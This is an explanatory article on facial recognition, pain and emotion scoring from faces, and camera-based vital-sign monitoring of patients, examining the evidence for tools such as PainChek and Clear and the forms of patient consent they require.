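# Facial recognition and emotion recognition used on patients without their consent

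## How systems read patients' faces, and what consent means

Hospitals, psychiatric wards and care homes now use software that analyzes images of their patients. Some of it identifies patients, some estimates pain or mood from their expressions, and some measures pulse and breathing from a distance. Staff do not always ask patients before using it, and people disagree about whether they must. Some consider the software ordinary care, like a thermometer. Others defend only its use for identifying people by face. A third group wants staff to ask each patient first, and a fourth wants hospitals to stop inferring emotions, even when the patient agrees.

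Inconsistent use of the term "facial recognition" makes the dispute harder to follow. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo applies it to nearly everything that software can do with a face. *Facial recognition AI technology in healthcare and the law* (Raposo, 2024) uses it for hospital check-in, pain tracking and the diagnosis of genetic syndromes. Engineers divide these uses into two kinds. Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these algorithms, separates recognition, which establishes who is in an image, from analysis, which establishes something else about the image. The distinction matters for consent because a patient may accept one and object to the other.

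Joan, an imagined patient, is 78, has mild dementia and has just broken her hip. At the hospital's front desk, a camera confirms her identity. After surgery, a nurse uses an app to score her pain. At night, a camera on the wall measures her pulse and breathing. All three systems start from a picture of Joan but otherwise have little in common.

### Identifying Joan at check-in

Facial recognition software compares a face with stored faces to establish who a person is. *Biometric recognition*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sets out the steps. A camera captures an image of a patient's face, and an algorithm turns its distinctive features into a string of numbers. The string looks nothing like a face, and only another algorithm can use it. In a step called enrolment, the hospital stores the string as the patient's reference, or template.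 On the patient's next visit, the system turns a new picture into a new string, the probe, and compares it with the template.

The result is a similarity score. Two pictures of the same woman never produce identical strings, because light, angle and age all change the picture, so the system reports a match when the score is at or above a set threshold. Suppose Joan's stored photograph is six years old and scores 0.62 against today's. The system accepts her if the threshold is 0.60, but if it is 0.65 the system rejects her and the receptionist asks for her date of birth instead. The lower threshold would also open Joan's record to a stranger who looks like her and scores 0.61, which the higher one would prevent.

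NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the false match rate as the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate as the share of comparisons between two pictures of one person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, and no setting eliminates both errors. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy. In a hospital, a high threshold makes sense because a false match can show the surgeon another person's allergies, while a missed match takes an extra minute at the desk.

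Raposo describes a facial recognition system's score as a percentage, the likelihood that the patient is who she claims to be. NIST warns against reading scores this way. Each developer picks its own scale, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance of a match.

The desk checked Joan's face against one claimed identity, which is verification. If an ambulance brings in an unconscious man with no papers, the hospital can only search his face against everyone it has enrolled, which is identification. This works only if he enrolled on an earlier visit, and it is harder because the algorithm has to give a low score to every wrong person on the list. If a single comparison produces a false match one time in a million and the hospital has 200,000 templates, the chance of at least one false match for a man who is not on the list is 1 − (1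 − 0.000001)^200,000, or about 18 per cent. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which fits some algorithms better than others, but a threshold that is safe for verification can still be unsafe for a search. A hospital can also have the software return a short list of candidates for a nurse to check. Grother contrasts this with "lights out" use, where nobody reviews the system's answer.

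A single threshold also produces different error rates for different groups. NIST tested one algorithm on a gallery of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings, using a fixed threshold. When it searched for women who were not in the gallery, searches for East Asian women returned a wrong person about 200 times as often as searches for East European women, and searches for West African women did so about 19 times as often. The gallery held over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, and a larger group offers more chances of a false match, but that accounts for only a small part of the 200-fold gap. It held fewer than half as many West African women as East European women. NIST cautions that the figures do not carry over to other galleries, so a hospital would have to measure its own error rates.

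Leading facial recognition algorithms are now very accurate. Grother's summary for 2026 is that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old and the picture is good enough. The remaining errors come from very poor images, long-term ageing, childhood and injury, all of which are common in hospitals. The best results also depend on a face turned almost straight to the camera, and a camera is unlikely to get that view of a patient on a trolley with an oxygen mask.

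An ordinary photograph of Joan on her file is personal information. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law that Britain has kept in its own version, it becomes biometric data only when technical processing turns it into something that can single her out. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) adds that a system built to identify people handles the most protected kind of data from the moment it collects a face, even if the search finds nobody, so this applies to visitors who never enrolled.

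### Scoring pain and emotion from expressions

Two days after surgery, Joan is confused, and she shrugs when the nurse asks about her pain. Clinicians treat the patient's own report as the primary measure of pain, but *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* acknowledges that the usual scales work less well for people with cognitive impairment. Software such as PainChek, an Australian app that scores pain in people with dementia, is sold to address this problem.

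Reading pain from a face is a form of face analysis, which detects a characteristic without needing to identify the person. Most pain reading is based on the Facial Action Coding System, which psychologists developed to describe any expression as a combination of small movements called action units. Fang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) count 44 of them in *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models*. Action unit 4 is a lowered brow, 6 a raised cheek, 7 a tightened eyelid, 9 a wrinkled nose, 10 a raised upper lip and 43 closed eyes. Trained coders can score them by hand, frame by frame, but the work is slow, so developers train software to do it. The software either reports whether a unit is present or estimates its strength, usually from 0 to 5.

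A formula can then turn the units into a pain score. The best known is the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity score, which *SynPAIN* (2025) states as follows:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

The scale runs from 0 to 16. Only the higher of the cheek and eyelid scores counts, and only the higher of the nose and upper lip scores. If Joan's brow scores 3, her cheek 2, her eyelid 4, her nose 1 and her upper lip 0, and her eyes are shut, which scores 1, her total is 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9, calculated without anyone asking her anything.

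Newer systems learn the link between movements and pain from examples that people have labelled, rather than using the fixed formula. For *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) filmed 61 patients after surgery in a Beijing intensive care unit, a minute at a time, with a camera a metre above the nose. A nurse and a doctor rated each patient's pain on a standard bedside scale from 0 to 8, which gave 251 labelled recordings. The team used an open-source program to measure 17 action units in every frame, then trained several models to predict the staff's rating from those measurements.

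The best model told severe pain from no pain 85 per cent of the time and mild pain from no pain 71 per cent of the time. The set held 98 recordings without pain, 75 with mild pain and 78 with severe pain, so a program that always answered "no pain" would have scored about 56 per cent on the severe comparison and 57 per cent on the mild one. The model therefore beat that baseline by about 29 percentage points for severe pain but only 14 for mild pain. The test was also easier than use on a ward would be, because Cui and colleagues excluded anyone with dementia, delirium, a psychiatric history or a facial injury, and anyone who could not or would not report pain. Joan would have been excluded for two of these reasons.

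The software's predictions depend as much on how the training data is labeled as on the model. The nurse and the doctor agreed closely, but facial expression is one of the four parts of their scale, so the software was partly learning to predict a judgment that people had already made from the same face. In the UNBC-McMaster recordings, which Fang and colleagues describe, 25 adults with shoulder pain rated their own pain, and observers rated it too. In the BioVid recordings, researchers applied heat to healthy volunteers and used the strength of the heat as the label. *Pain in 3D* (2025) objects that the strength of a stimulus need not match the person's expression or the pain they feel. Whichever label developers choose, the software predicts that label and has no separate access to the pain.

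Emotion recognition, software that infers a person's emotional state, can use the voice, body signals or words as well as the face. In *A Weighted Facial Expression Analysis for Pain Level Estimation*, the program multiplies the strength of each facial movement, called an action unit, by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the expression into happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear or disgust. Different expressions share many of these movements. A raised cheek adds to the pain score and is also half of the usual measure of a smile. According to research that *OpenAHBU* (2026) reviews, pain and disgust share the lowered brow, the tightened eye and the wrinkled nose or raised lip, and the clearest difference is that the eye tightens more in pain. Nicole Martinez-Martin, a bioethicist at Stanford, told Think Global Health that training these systems depends on subjective human judgments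 about how people express emotion.

It is debatable whether a pain score counts as emotion recognition, since the International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as a "sensory and emotional experience". Anyone who wants to ban emotion recognition on wards has to decide whether the ban covers Joan's pain app. A recorded guess at her mood is affect data, whatever signal it came from, and it may not identify her.

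### Measuring pulse and breathing at night

The camera on the wall of Joan's room measures her heart rate and breathing. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin of her face, and blood absorbs light, so the skin reflects slightly less light at each beat. The change is too small for a person to see. *Seconds Matter* (Khan, Boda and colleagues, 2026) explains how software amplifies it, filters out flicker and movement, and recovers a pulse wave. If the colour rises and falls 1.2 times a second, the heart rate is 72 beats a minute. The software measures breathing by tracking the rise and fall of the shoulders or chest. Neither measurement requires a template or an emotion label.

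Camera monitoring on wards usually collects more than a patient's pulse. *Vision based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards* (Patient Safety Learning, 2022) defines these systems as covering pulse and breathing, some estimate of the patient's location, activity or behaviour, and some form of video, which may be blurred. *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, a guide from the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services in England, describes infrared cameras and clips of up to 15 seconds, clear or blurred. A clip of a woman getting out of bed is very different from a pulse reading, even when the same camera supplies both. According to the guide, the technology was in widespread use in England by 2018.

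Accuracy depends heavily on whether the patient keeps still. Khan and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the system, filmed people for 15 seconds as they sat a metre from the camera. The heart rate was within 10 beats a minute of the reference in 98.5 per cent of cases, but only 199 of the 289 recordings of that length were good enough to use. Padaki, Zarzour and colleagues (2026) got a heart rate from 83 per cent of attempts in a Texas emergency department, and those readings were very close to the hospital monitor's (*Clinical validation of non-contact vital signs in an emergency department setting*).

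A Dutch intensive care study resembles Joan's night more closely. Cramer, van Esch and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical validation of video-based vital sign monitoring in the intensive care unit*, filmed 35 patients for up to 24 hours each, and about two thirds of the footage was usable. In that footage, 82 per cent of heart-rate readings fell within 5 beats of the bedside monitor, and 64 per cent of breathing readings fell within 3 breaths. Movement was the main source of error for breathing. Filming in low light requires infrared, but the team used a colour camera and discarded footage that was too dark. Its figures therefore leave out the hours when a night camera is most useful. Every patient had fair skin, and Khan and colleagues lost their recordings of the darkest-skinned patients to a technical fault, so neither study shows how well the method works on those patients.

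### Forms of permission

Joan gives, withholds or loses the power to give permission at several points in her stay, and the word "consent" covers quite different events.

A receptionist offers to find Joan's record from her face or from a card, and Joan says yes to using her face. This is explicit consent, a clear and specific statement that she can later withdraw. She has a choice because she could show a card instead. Several of the ICO's examples also include an alternative, such as an employer that lets staff unlock a work account with either their face or a password.

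When a nurse brings over a blood pressure cuff and Joan holds out her arm, she gives implied consent: staff read her agreement from what she does. *Decision making and consent*, guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, takes a proportionate approach, in which the consent process depends on the risk, the complexity of the decision and how quickly someone has to make it. Defenders of ward software can fairly point to this, but implied consent works for the cuff because Joan can see it and knows what it does. Lying in bed under a camera does not show that she agrees to a pain score or a pulse trace she has never heard of. Martinez-Martin (2019) argues in *What Are Important Ethical Implications of Using Facial Recognition Technology* that patients generally may not know their pictures can yield further clinical information, so hospitals need consent for each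 purpose of analysis as well as for collecting and storing the pictures.

After surgery Joan is too confused to follow an explanation, but her doctors cannot simply assume that she is unable to decide. Medical Protection's *Consent*, advice from an organisation that supports doctors in legal trouble, calls for a formal assessment when a patient appears to lack capacity, and for helping her make her own decision where possible. If Joan does lack capacity, her daughter can give proxy consent if she has the legal authority to decide for her. In England, a relative without that authority can tell staff what Joan would have wanted but cannot consent on her behalf. Staff must then make a best-interests decision, guided by Joan's interests and known wishes. Her confusion may also lift by the weekend, and she could then decide for herself.

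Notice and opt-out are weaker than explicit consent. With notice, the hospital tells patients what it is doing, on a poster or in a leaflet, but doesn't ask them to agree. Under an opt-out, the system runs unless the patient objects, so silence counts as agreement. This can be fair to an alert patient who has read the leaflet, but it doesn't protect a sedated patient, who can't object.

English bodies have not agreed on one standard. The CQC wants vision-based technology used only with the patient's consent, or in the patient's best interests through a recognised process. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Use of digital monitoring technology in mental health settings* (2025) opposes blanket use but calls for consent "where appropriate", which gives clinicians more discretion. Under NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*,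 clinicians consider whether the technology is the least restrictive way to care for the patient, a test a hospital could meet without asking the patient.

### What "without consent" can mean

*Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* reports complaints from campaigners in England that hospitals do not always ask for consent to camera systems such as Oxevision. Those complaints can describe at least four situations, which need different remedies.

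In the simplest case, Joan gets no notice and never learns that the software ran. This is easy to do because a camera can capture her face from across a corridor, whereas a fingerprint reader needs her finger. Raposo notes that the analysis can take place with or without the person's knowledge. A patient who does not know about the analysis cannot object to it, ask for the footage or complain about an error.

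Sometimes patients are told about monitoring but cannot refuse it. A sign on the ward door says that cameras measure vital signs in every bedroom. Joan dislikes this, but nobody can offer her a room without a camera. The hospital has been open with her, which has some value, but it has not asked her permission.

Consent may also be in the admission papers. Joan signed eleven pages while in pain, and a clause on page nine allowed "digital monitoring and imaging for care purposes". Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told Think Global Health that consent to a photograph does not extend to biometric capture. The same reasoning applies to a clause too vague for her to know that software would score her expressions. This kind of consent is the hardest for outsiders to judge, because the hospital has a record of it and the patient can truthfully say that nobody asked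 her.

The most serious case is when staff override a refusal. Cramer and colleagues screened 48 patients for their camera study and left out the seven who declined. A ward that switches the system on for everyone doesn't find out who would refuse. If Joan has capacity, says no, and staff leave the camera running, they have overridden a decision that was hers to make. If she lacks capacity and objects, the position is less clear. Staff may still lawfully decide that monitoring is in her best interests, but they have to weigh her distress, and a decision that ignores it is hard to call a best-interests decision.

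## The case for face analysis as ordinary clinical care

A nurse who sees a patient wince while turning over in bed does not ask permission to notice the wince. She offers a painkiller and writes "pain on movement" in the notes. People who regard face analysis as ordinary care argue that software looking for the same wince does part of the nurse's job, and that a hospital needs no more permission for the software than for the nurse.

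Observers already rely on the face when a patient cannot describe pain. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia*, a 2025 review of 34 studies by Smrke, Milošič and colleagues, found that facial expression was the most common sign of pain, reported in 20 of the studies. In 29 of them, the researchers relied on human observers alone.

Staff assess pain unevenly. According to Smrke and colleagues, the standard observation scales have poor or unproven reliability, staff do not always use them, and the ratings do not always correspond to any particular behaviour. Software applies the same rule to every face, whoever is on shift. Brett and Severn, who reviewed PainChek for Canadian health services in 2023, describe an Australian study that supports the claim that the software is consistent. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents of care homes had lower total pain scores than other residents,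 but the gap disappeared when the researchers counted only the part that the camera scores. Carers' bias, or their lack of training in how different people show pain, would explain this, but so might the narrow range of the camera's part, which leaves less room for a gap to appear.

The strongest argument is that requiring consent would deny face analysis to patients who cannot report their pain. A patient who can talk may refuse the software and still tell the nurse that her hip hurts, but a patient with advanced dementia cannot, and staff often miss her pain. *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia* criticises the assessment required in US nursing homes for asking residents to recall their pain over the past five days. Untreated pain can also make people agitated or aggressive, which can look like bad behaviour. Staff may respond with antipsychotic drugs, which *Towards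 person-centered pain management in dementia* (Félix, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) links to a higher risk of death. Kimberly Bergen-Jackson, the nurse researcher who led PainChek's US trial, said in an interview with PainChek that people who can no longer report pain "often stop being assessed for pain".

The Care Inspectorate's *Digital social care* (2026) describes a Scottish pilot in which the 21 participating care services had no documented pain assessments at the start. Staff then completed 9,693 with PainChek, and 2,200 of these indicated pain. A paper scale introduced with the same training and attention might have done as well, so the pilot does not prove the value of the camera. It does show that the alternative to the app is sometimes no assessment at all. If a home had to wait for a distant relative to return a consent form, some residents would be in pain for longer.

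### How PainChek produces a score

*A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System* (Atee, Hoti and Hughes, 2018) describes the app's design. A carer opens the resident's profile on a phone or tablet and points the camera at their face for three seconds. The software locates and maps the face, then checks for nine of the action units, or facial movements, that signal pain. Each movement scores one point if present and none if absent, whereas the Prkachin and Solomon formula grades the strength of most movements.

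The carer then works through a checklist of yes-or-no items: nine about the voice, seven about movement, seven about behaviour, four about activity and six about the body. The items include crying, restlessness, distress, confusion and disturbed sleep. The app adds everything together to give a score from 0 to 42. A score of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain, and 16 or more severe pain.

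Suppose the camera finds four of the nine movements in Joan's face. The nurse ticks one item for her voice, three for movement, two for behaviour (distressed and confused), one for disturbed sleep and one for her body. The total is 12, which is moderate pain. But Joan's confusion may come from her dementia or the anaesthetic rather than pain, and without that tick she would score 11, which is mild.

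The camera can contribute at most 9 of PainChek's 42 points. Even a face showing every sign of pain would score only "mild" alone, and a carer could record severe pain in a patient whose face showed nothing. This supports the case for treating PainChek as ordinary care, since most of it is a familiar checklist that a person fills in. It also weakens the claim that the software removes human judgment from the score. Six of the checklist items are hard to complete in a hospital because they require a week's knowledge of the patient. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, found that two people scoring the same patient agreed more closely without those six items.

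Staff can also assess pain without the camera. According to PainChek's *Warnings and Cautions*, a scan may fail if the face is hidden, the light is poor, the resident moves too much, or the device upsets her. The carer can then score the face by hand. In the US version, PainChek advises switching to another observation scale. A resident who turns away from the phone can therefore still be assessed, so she loses less when staff respect her refusal than one would expect from the argument about patients who cannot speak.

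### How well the scores agree with other scales

PainChek is meant for patients who cannot report their pain reliably, so researchers can only compare the app with another observer's judgment. Most have used the Abbey Pain Scale, on which a nurse scores each of six signs, including vocal sounds, facial expression and body language, from 0 to 3.

In the developers' first two studies, of 40 and 34 Australian care-home residents, PainChek totals correlated closely with Abbey totals, at 0.88 and 0.91 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Further analysis of the second group found an accuracy of 95 per cent. All three developers worked for the company and held shares in it. Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*, collected 302 paired assessments, but from only 22 people, and two of the five authors were developers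 of the app. Brett and Severn concluded that people at the company had funded or carried out all the available studies, on small groups that were 90 to 100 per cent white. None of the studies measured whether the app improved pain treatment.

Sampson and colleagues, none of whom lists a post at PainChek, tested the app on 63 patients with dementia in two London hospitals. Its scores at rest had a correlation of 0.76 with the Abbey scale. With PAINAD, another observation scale, the correlation was 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement. PainChek agreed less with the other scales on pain categories than on total scores. It put 103 of 120 readings at rest (86 per cent) in the "no pain" category, while the Abbey scale found at least mild pain in 27 of the 63 patients and PAINAD found pain in 25. Either PainChek misses mild pain or the other scales overestimate it, and the patients could not say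 which.

Two people using PainChek on the same patient at rest chose the same category 78 per cent of the time. Because nearly every reading was "no pain", they would have agreed about three quarters of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15. Sampson and colleagues also report a score of 0.76 on a measure designed for such lopsided data.

The US trial was larger. PainChek recruited residents from five nursing homes, four in Iowa and one in New York. The company's recent publicity gives the number as 105, while its user documentation reports 104 enrolled and 103 analysed. All had moderate to severe dementia and could not reliably report pain. In up to ten weekly sessions, one rater used PainChek and another used the Abbey scale, at rest and after movement, without seeing each other's results. The table gives the agreement for each level of pain,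 the 95 per cent interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well), and the share of residents who got the same PainChek category when staff repeated the assessment.

| Pain level | Agreement with Abbey | 95% interval | Target | Outcome | Same category on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 88.7–96.8% | Lower limit above 85% | Met | 82% |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0–76.1% | Lower limit above 73% | Missed | 56% |
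| Moderate | 75.0% | 65.4–86.8% | Estimate above 73% | Met | 53% |
| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7–100% | Estimate above 73% | Met | 25% |

The targets for moderate and severe pain were easier to meet than the target for mild pain because they applied to the estimate itself, not the lower end of its confidence interval. The app would have missed both if they had applied to the lower end too. Few residents had severe pain, and PainChek acknowledges that the app's ability to recognise it is uncertain.

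*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same trial, adds figures that matter more to a nurse using the app. When PainChek showed no pain, the Abbey rater agreed 75.5 per cent of the time, so the other rater saw pain in roughly one in four of these cases. When PainChek showed severe pain, the Abbey rater agreed 38.3 per cent of the time. The app was more consistent than the Abbey scale on repeat testing, scoring 0.73 against 0.59, where 1 means identical results. Two of the abstract's five authors work for PainChek, and the company used the trial to support its application to the US regulator. Neither the abstract nor the company's summary names a funder.

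The Abbey scale is a weak standard for judging PainChek. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, rates the evidence for the scale as limited. Agreement between the two therefore shows that the app performs much like a nurse with a short form. That is nearly enough to support the ordinary-care position, which treats the app as a replacement for the form. The evidence does not show that the app's score measures pain more reliably than the nurse's judgment.

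### What the US regulator approved

In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to sell PainChek Adult. The company had applied through the De Novo route, for devices with no equivalent on the market. The FDA placed PainChek Adult in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and set "special controls" for it and for similar devices that follow.

The FDA's permission covers only non-verbal patients diagnosed with moderate to severe dementia who live in nursing homes. Users must be trained doctors, nurses, nursing assistants, clinical psychologists, physical therapists or occupational therapists, and the device is available only on prescription. Joan would not qualify, because she is in hospital, has mild dementia and can usually speak. The FDA also limits the app to adjunctive use, so staff must read the score alongside all the other clinical information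 and may not use it as a diagnosis by itself.

The special controls require clinical testing under the expected conditions of use, on data from the intended patients. The testing must show accuracy and test-retest reliability against a relevant clinical standard. The manufacturer must also verify and validate the software, analyse its hazards and describe its algorithms, inputs and outputs in detail. A usability assessment must show that the intended users can operate the device correctly and interpret its output after reading only the instructions.

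The remaining control is labelling, for which the FDA lists five items. The label must summarise the clinical tests, including their results, selection criteria and patient demographics. It must describe the patients whose data were used to develop the algorithm. It must also identify the device's limitations and any groups for whom it may not work or has not been validated. It must state that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool, and explain how to interpret the output and the risks of misreading it.

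None of these controls concerns consent or privacy, because the risks the FDA identified all involve a wrong or misread score that leads staff to treat pain inappropriately or leave it untreated. A nursing home could satisfy every condition on the label and never tell a resident's family about the camera. The omission does not mean the FDA considers consent unnecessary, since the agency notes that its decision does not settle whether the device complies with other federal laws.

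### Consent in the trials and in care homes

Researchers obtained formal agreement for the people they studied. In the US trial, a legally authorised representative had to sign a consent form for each resident. Proxies also gave written consent in the developers' Australian studies. In London, research staff first assessed each patient's capacity to decide. Only one of the 63 patients consented personally. A relative agreed on behalf of 56, and for the other six the researchers asked a senior staff member who was not directly involved in the patient's care.

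Homes that use the app every day report a looser process. CQC's *Implementing a pain assessment tool* describes St Mary's Mount, a 30-bed English home where senior staff took the training and then informed the rest of the team and the families in a newsletter. The home now completes more than 300 assessments a month. Orchard Care Homes, which uses PainChek in all 23 of its homes, told the CQC that it held discussions with families and explained the app to the person being assessed. It did not at first record residents' feedback. Neither account mentions a signature or a way to decline, and a newsletter does not inform residents who cannot read it.

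PainChek's *Data consent policy* (2018) requires anyone using the app to have the consent of the person they are assessing. Many of the people the app is designed for cannot give it. The policy also has the user, usually a carer, agree to the collection and use of the patient's information, though a carer's job does not give her the authority to accept this for a resident. By contrast, PainChek's *Privacy information for patients and residents* states that the facility has decided the technology is in the resident's best interests and has identified a legal basis for using the information. A best-interests decision ought to concern one person, and a facility-wide decision to adopt an app cannot take account of a resident who hates having a phone held up to her face.

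Research rightly has stricter rules, because a trial uses people partly for the benefit of others, whereas a pain assessment is for the patient herself. Requiring signed forms on the ward, as in the trial, would also probably leave many patients without the app. Only 79 of the 142 patients and relatives Sampson and colleagues approached agreed even to meet a researcher, though some may have objected to the research or to an extra visitor during an illness rather than to the camera.

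Care has its own standard of consent, though, and it applies to ordinary care too. The CQC advises that people must usually consent to care whether or not it involves technology, but a gesture can be enough, as with Joan and the blood pressure cuff. The comparison with ordinary care therefore supports asking for consent in an ordinary way rather than not asking at all.

Getting consent is manageable for a resident with advanced dementia. When the resident moves in, before pain becomes urgent, staff can talk to the person with authority to decide, or to the family if nobody has it. Brett and Severn recommend getting the legal guardian's consent. They also describe a study in which families and carers found PainChek useful but some raised privacy concerns, which suggests that relatives would have questions. One conversation can cover routine scans for months. A daughter who likes the app because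 it reassures her may need reminding that the decision should rest on what her mother would have wanted. Her mother's own reaction still counts on the day, and if the phone distresses the resident, staff can put it away and use the checklist.

### The record that the scan leaves

PainChek says its software analyses the three-second face scan on the phone, without saving the image, sending it anywhere or using it to train the software. For the image itself, this is a good answer to critics who object that software creates data while a nurse's glance leaves nothing behind.

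The score, a count of pain signs, leaves the phone along with the resident's name, date of birth and gender, and PainChek keeps these in its database on Amazon's servers. Staff can also add a profile photograph, which goes to the same database, and record the resident's voice. Brett and Severn warned that a data breach would expose facial images on the company's web portal. The notice for residents, however, says that the app's information "is not transferred or otherwise disclosed to PainChek". That may be legally correct if the home controls the data and the company only hosts them, but a relative who read only the notice would get the wrong idea of where the scores are stored.

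Defenders can reply that nurses have always kept pain charts and that the record is useful. At St Mary's Mount, the app showed no pain in a resident who took regular painkillers, so the GP changed the prescription to painkillers as required. The resident reportedly stayed free of pain. The case also shows how a stored score can mislead, since the painkillers may be the reason a patient shows no pain.

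Unlike paper charts, which usually stay in one home, PainChek's records leave the home where staff make them. Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026), in *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor*, analysed 2,125,022 assessments of 89,230 residents in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Staff made the assessments in routine care between 2018 and 2023, and PainChek supplied them to the researchers with identifying details removed. The researchers added up eleven checklist items, including screaming, crying and resisting care, to score the burden that residents place on professional carers. The burden score rose with the pain score, but the researchers cautioned that the two scores share items, which inflates the link.

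The research may help residents if it persuades homes to treat pain first. But a family that agreed to a pain check has not agreed to a study of how hard their mother is to look after. Hoti and colleagues explain that care providers have separate agreements with residents and their representatives about the use of de-identified data, but do not report how many people declined. The comparison with a nurse's glance justifies scanning a resident's face and recording the result in the notes, but reusing the data for research needs a separate justification.

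The comparison with ordinary care also depends on a person choosing to look. Brett and Severn mention Canadian researchers who are developing cameras that would read residents' expressions in their own rooms and alert staff to pain. Nurses don't watch one resident's face all day, so the makers of such a system could not use the argument that works for PainChek.

### Recognising genetic syndromes

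Doctors also read faces to diagnose rare conditions. Some genetic syndromes change the shape of the face, and a geneticist who notices upward-slanting eyes and a flat nasal bridge may test for Down syndrome. Software does this by comparing a photograph with patterns it has learned from photographs of people already diagnosed. It then gives the doctor a ranked list of syndromes to consider, and a genetic test confirms or excludes them. The software helps most with very rare conditions, which a doctor may never have seen.

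How useful the result is depends heavily on the setting. Software might, for example, flag 95 per cent of children with a syndrome and wrongly flag 1 per cent of those without it. If the syndrome affected one child in 10,000 and a health service ran the software on photographs of a million children, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right. In a clinic where one child in ten had the syndrome, about nine in ten alerts would be right.

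The ordinary-care argument is strongest in that clinic. The parents have brought their child to find out what is wrong, they can see the doctor take the picture, and they can ask what it is for. The argument is weaker for running the same software on photographs that a hospital took at check-in, because those families came for something else. The result can also affect people who were not at the appointment. An inherited condition in a child may mean that a parent or sister carries it too, and some relatives would rather not know.

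Parents normally consent for a young child, as a proxy does for an adult with dementia, but the child will usually grow up able to decide for herself. A clinic that keeps her photograph to compare with future patients may still have it after her parents' reason for agreeing no longer applies. A geneticist can look at her face without keeping an image, so a clinic that wants to keep one should ask about that separately from the diagnosis.

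## The case for identifying patients and visitors by face

Patients have always had to prove who they are so that receptionists open the right record. Hospitals that check faces at the front desk defend the software as a quicker and more reliable way to identify them. Some hospitals also use it at their entrances to pick out people they consider dangerous. This needs a separate defence, because patients at the desk can show a card instead. When a camera above the door compares people's faces with a list of unwanted visitors, they have no alternative and may never find out.

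### Why hospitals want face check-in

Suppose Joan shares her name and year of birth with another patient. A receptionist may open the other patient's record, or may find neither record and create a new one, splitting Joan's history in two. Comparing her face with the photograph on file would catch the first mistake and make the second less likely.

The evidence on wrong-patient errors mostly supports showing patients' photographs in their records, which is simpler than face matching. According to Biometric Update's *Clear brings biometric identity checks to Mount Sinai hospitals amid privacy scrutiny*, researchers have linked these photographs to fewer orders entered for the wrong patient. A doctor about to prescribe for Joan sees a stranger's face on the screen and stops. This needs no matching software, and it helps later in the visit, when the doctor may have several records open. With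 face matching at the desk, if staff enrol Joan's face under the other woman's record, every later match will open the wrong record, and staff will be less likely to check because the software has approved the match.

Fraud is a stronger reason, especially online. Someone who uses another patient's insurance leaves their own test results in that patient's record, and someone who gets into an online account can read the patient's medical history. No receptionist sees the person's face online, so matching a live picture to an identity document adds a check that the hospital would otherwise lack. In Biometric Update's *The new meatball surgery*, lawyers at Troutman Pepper also expect hospitals to use face matching to stop impostors at admission.

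Hospitals promote speed more than any other benefit. Hackensack Meridian Health (2025), a New Jersey network, promised check-in as simple as the airport lanes run by its supplier, Clear. Its cancer centre was to be the first in the United States where patients could sign in at a Clear kiosk by taking a photo, according to Meadowlands Media's *Hackensack Meridian Health teams with Clear*. Clear and Mount Sinai, a New York hospital network, said jointly that earlier installations had cut duplicate records and freed thousands of staff hours, but gave no before-and-after figures. Those installations also included kiosks and tablets, which would save receptionists time even if patients identified themselves with a card.

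### Mount Sinai and Clear

In 2026 Mount Sinai, which runs seven hospitals and more than 400 outpatient sites, announced that it would be the first health system in New York City to use Clear's identity service. A patient who signs up gives Clear a phone number and an email address, photographs a government-issued identity document and takes a selfie. Clear matches the selfie to the document and checks that a live person took it. After that, the patient can confirm their identity with a new selfie. This is verification, a comparison with one person's record, so it avoids the extra errors of searching a long list.

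The two published accounts of where patients encounter the system conflict. Mobile ID World's *CLEAR Brings Selfie-Based Check-In to Mount Sinai Ambulatory and Urgent Care Sites* describes it as part of routine check-in at all of those sites. Mount Sinai's undated patient page, *Using CLEAR to Access MyMountSinai*, offers it for opening an online account or resetting a password and says only that check-in "may" follow. The hospital is the better authority on its own services, so face check-in at its clinics should count as planned until Mount Sinai says otherwise.

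Clear holds the pictures, and Mount Sinai says that it stores no image data, gives Clear no health information and does not allow the biometric data to go to government agencies. Patients can ask Clear to delete their data at any time. The hospital also says that if face check-in begins, Clear will not learn which site a patient visited. Clear would still know that a person had used it to reach a Mount Sinai account, and the hospital does not explain what would happen if a court ordered Clear to hand over its records.

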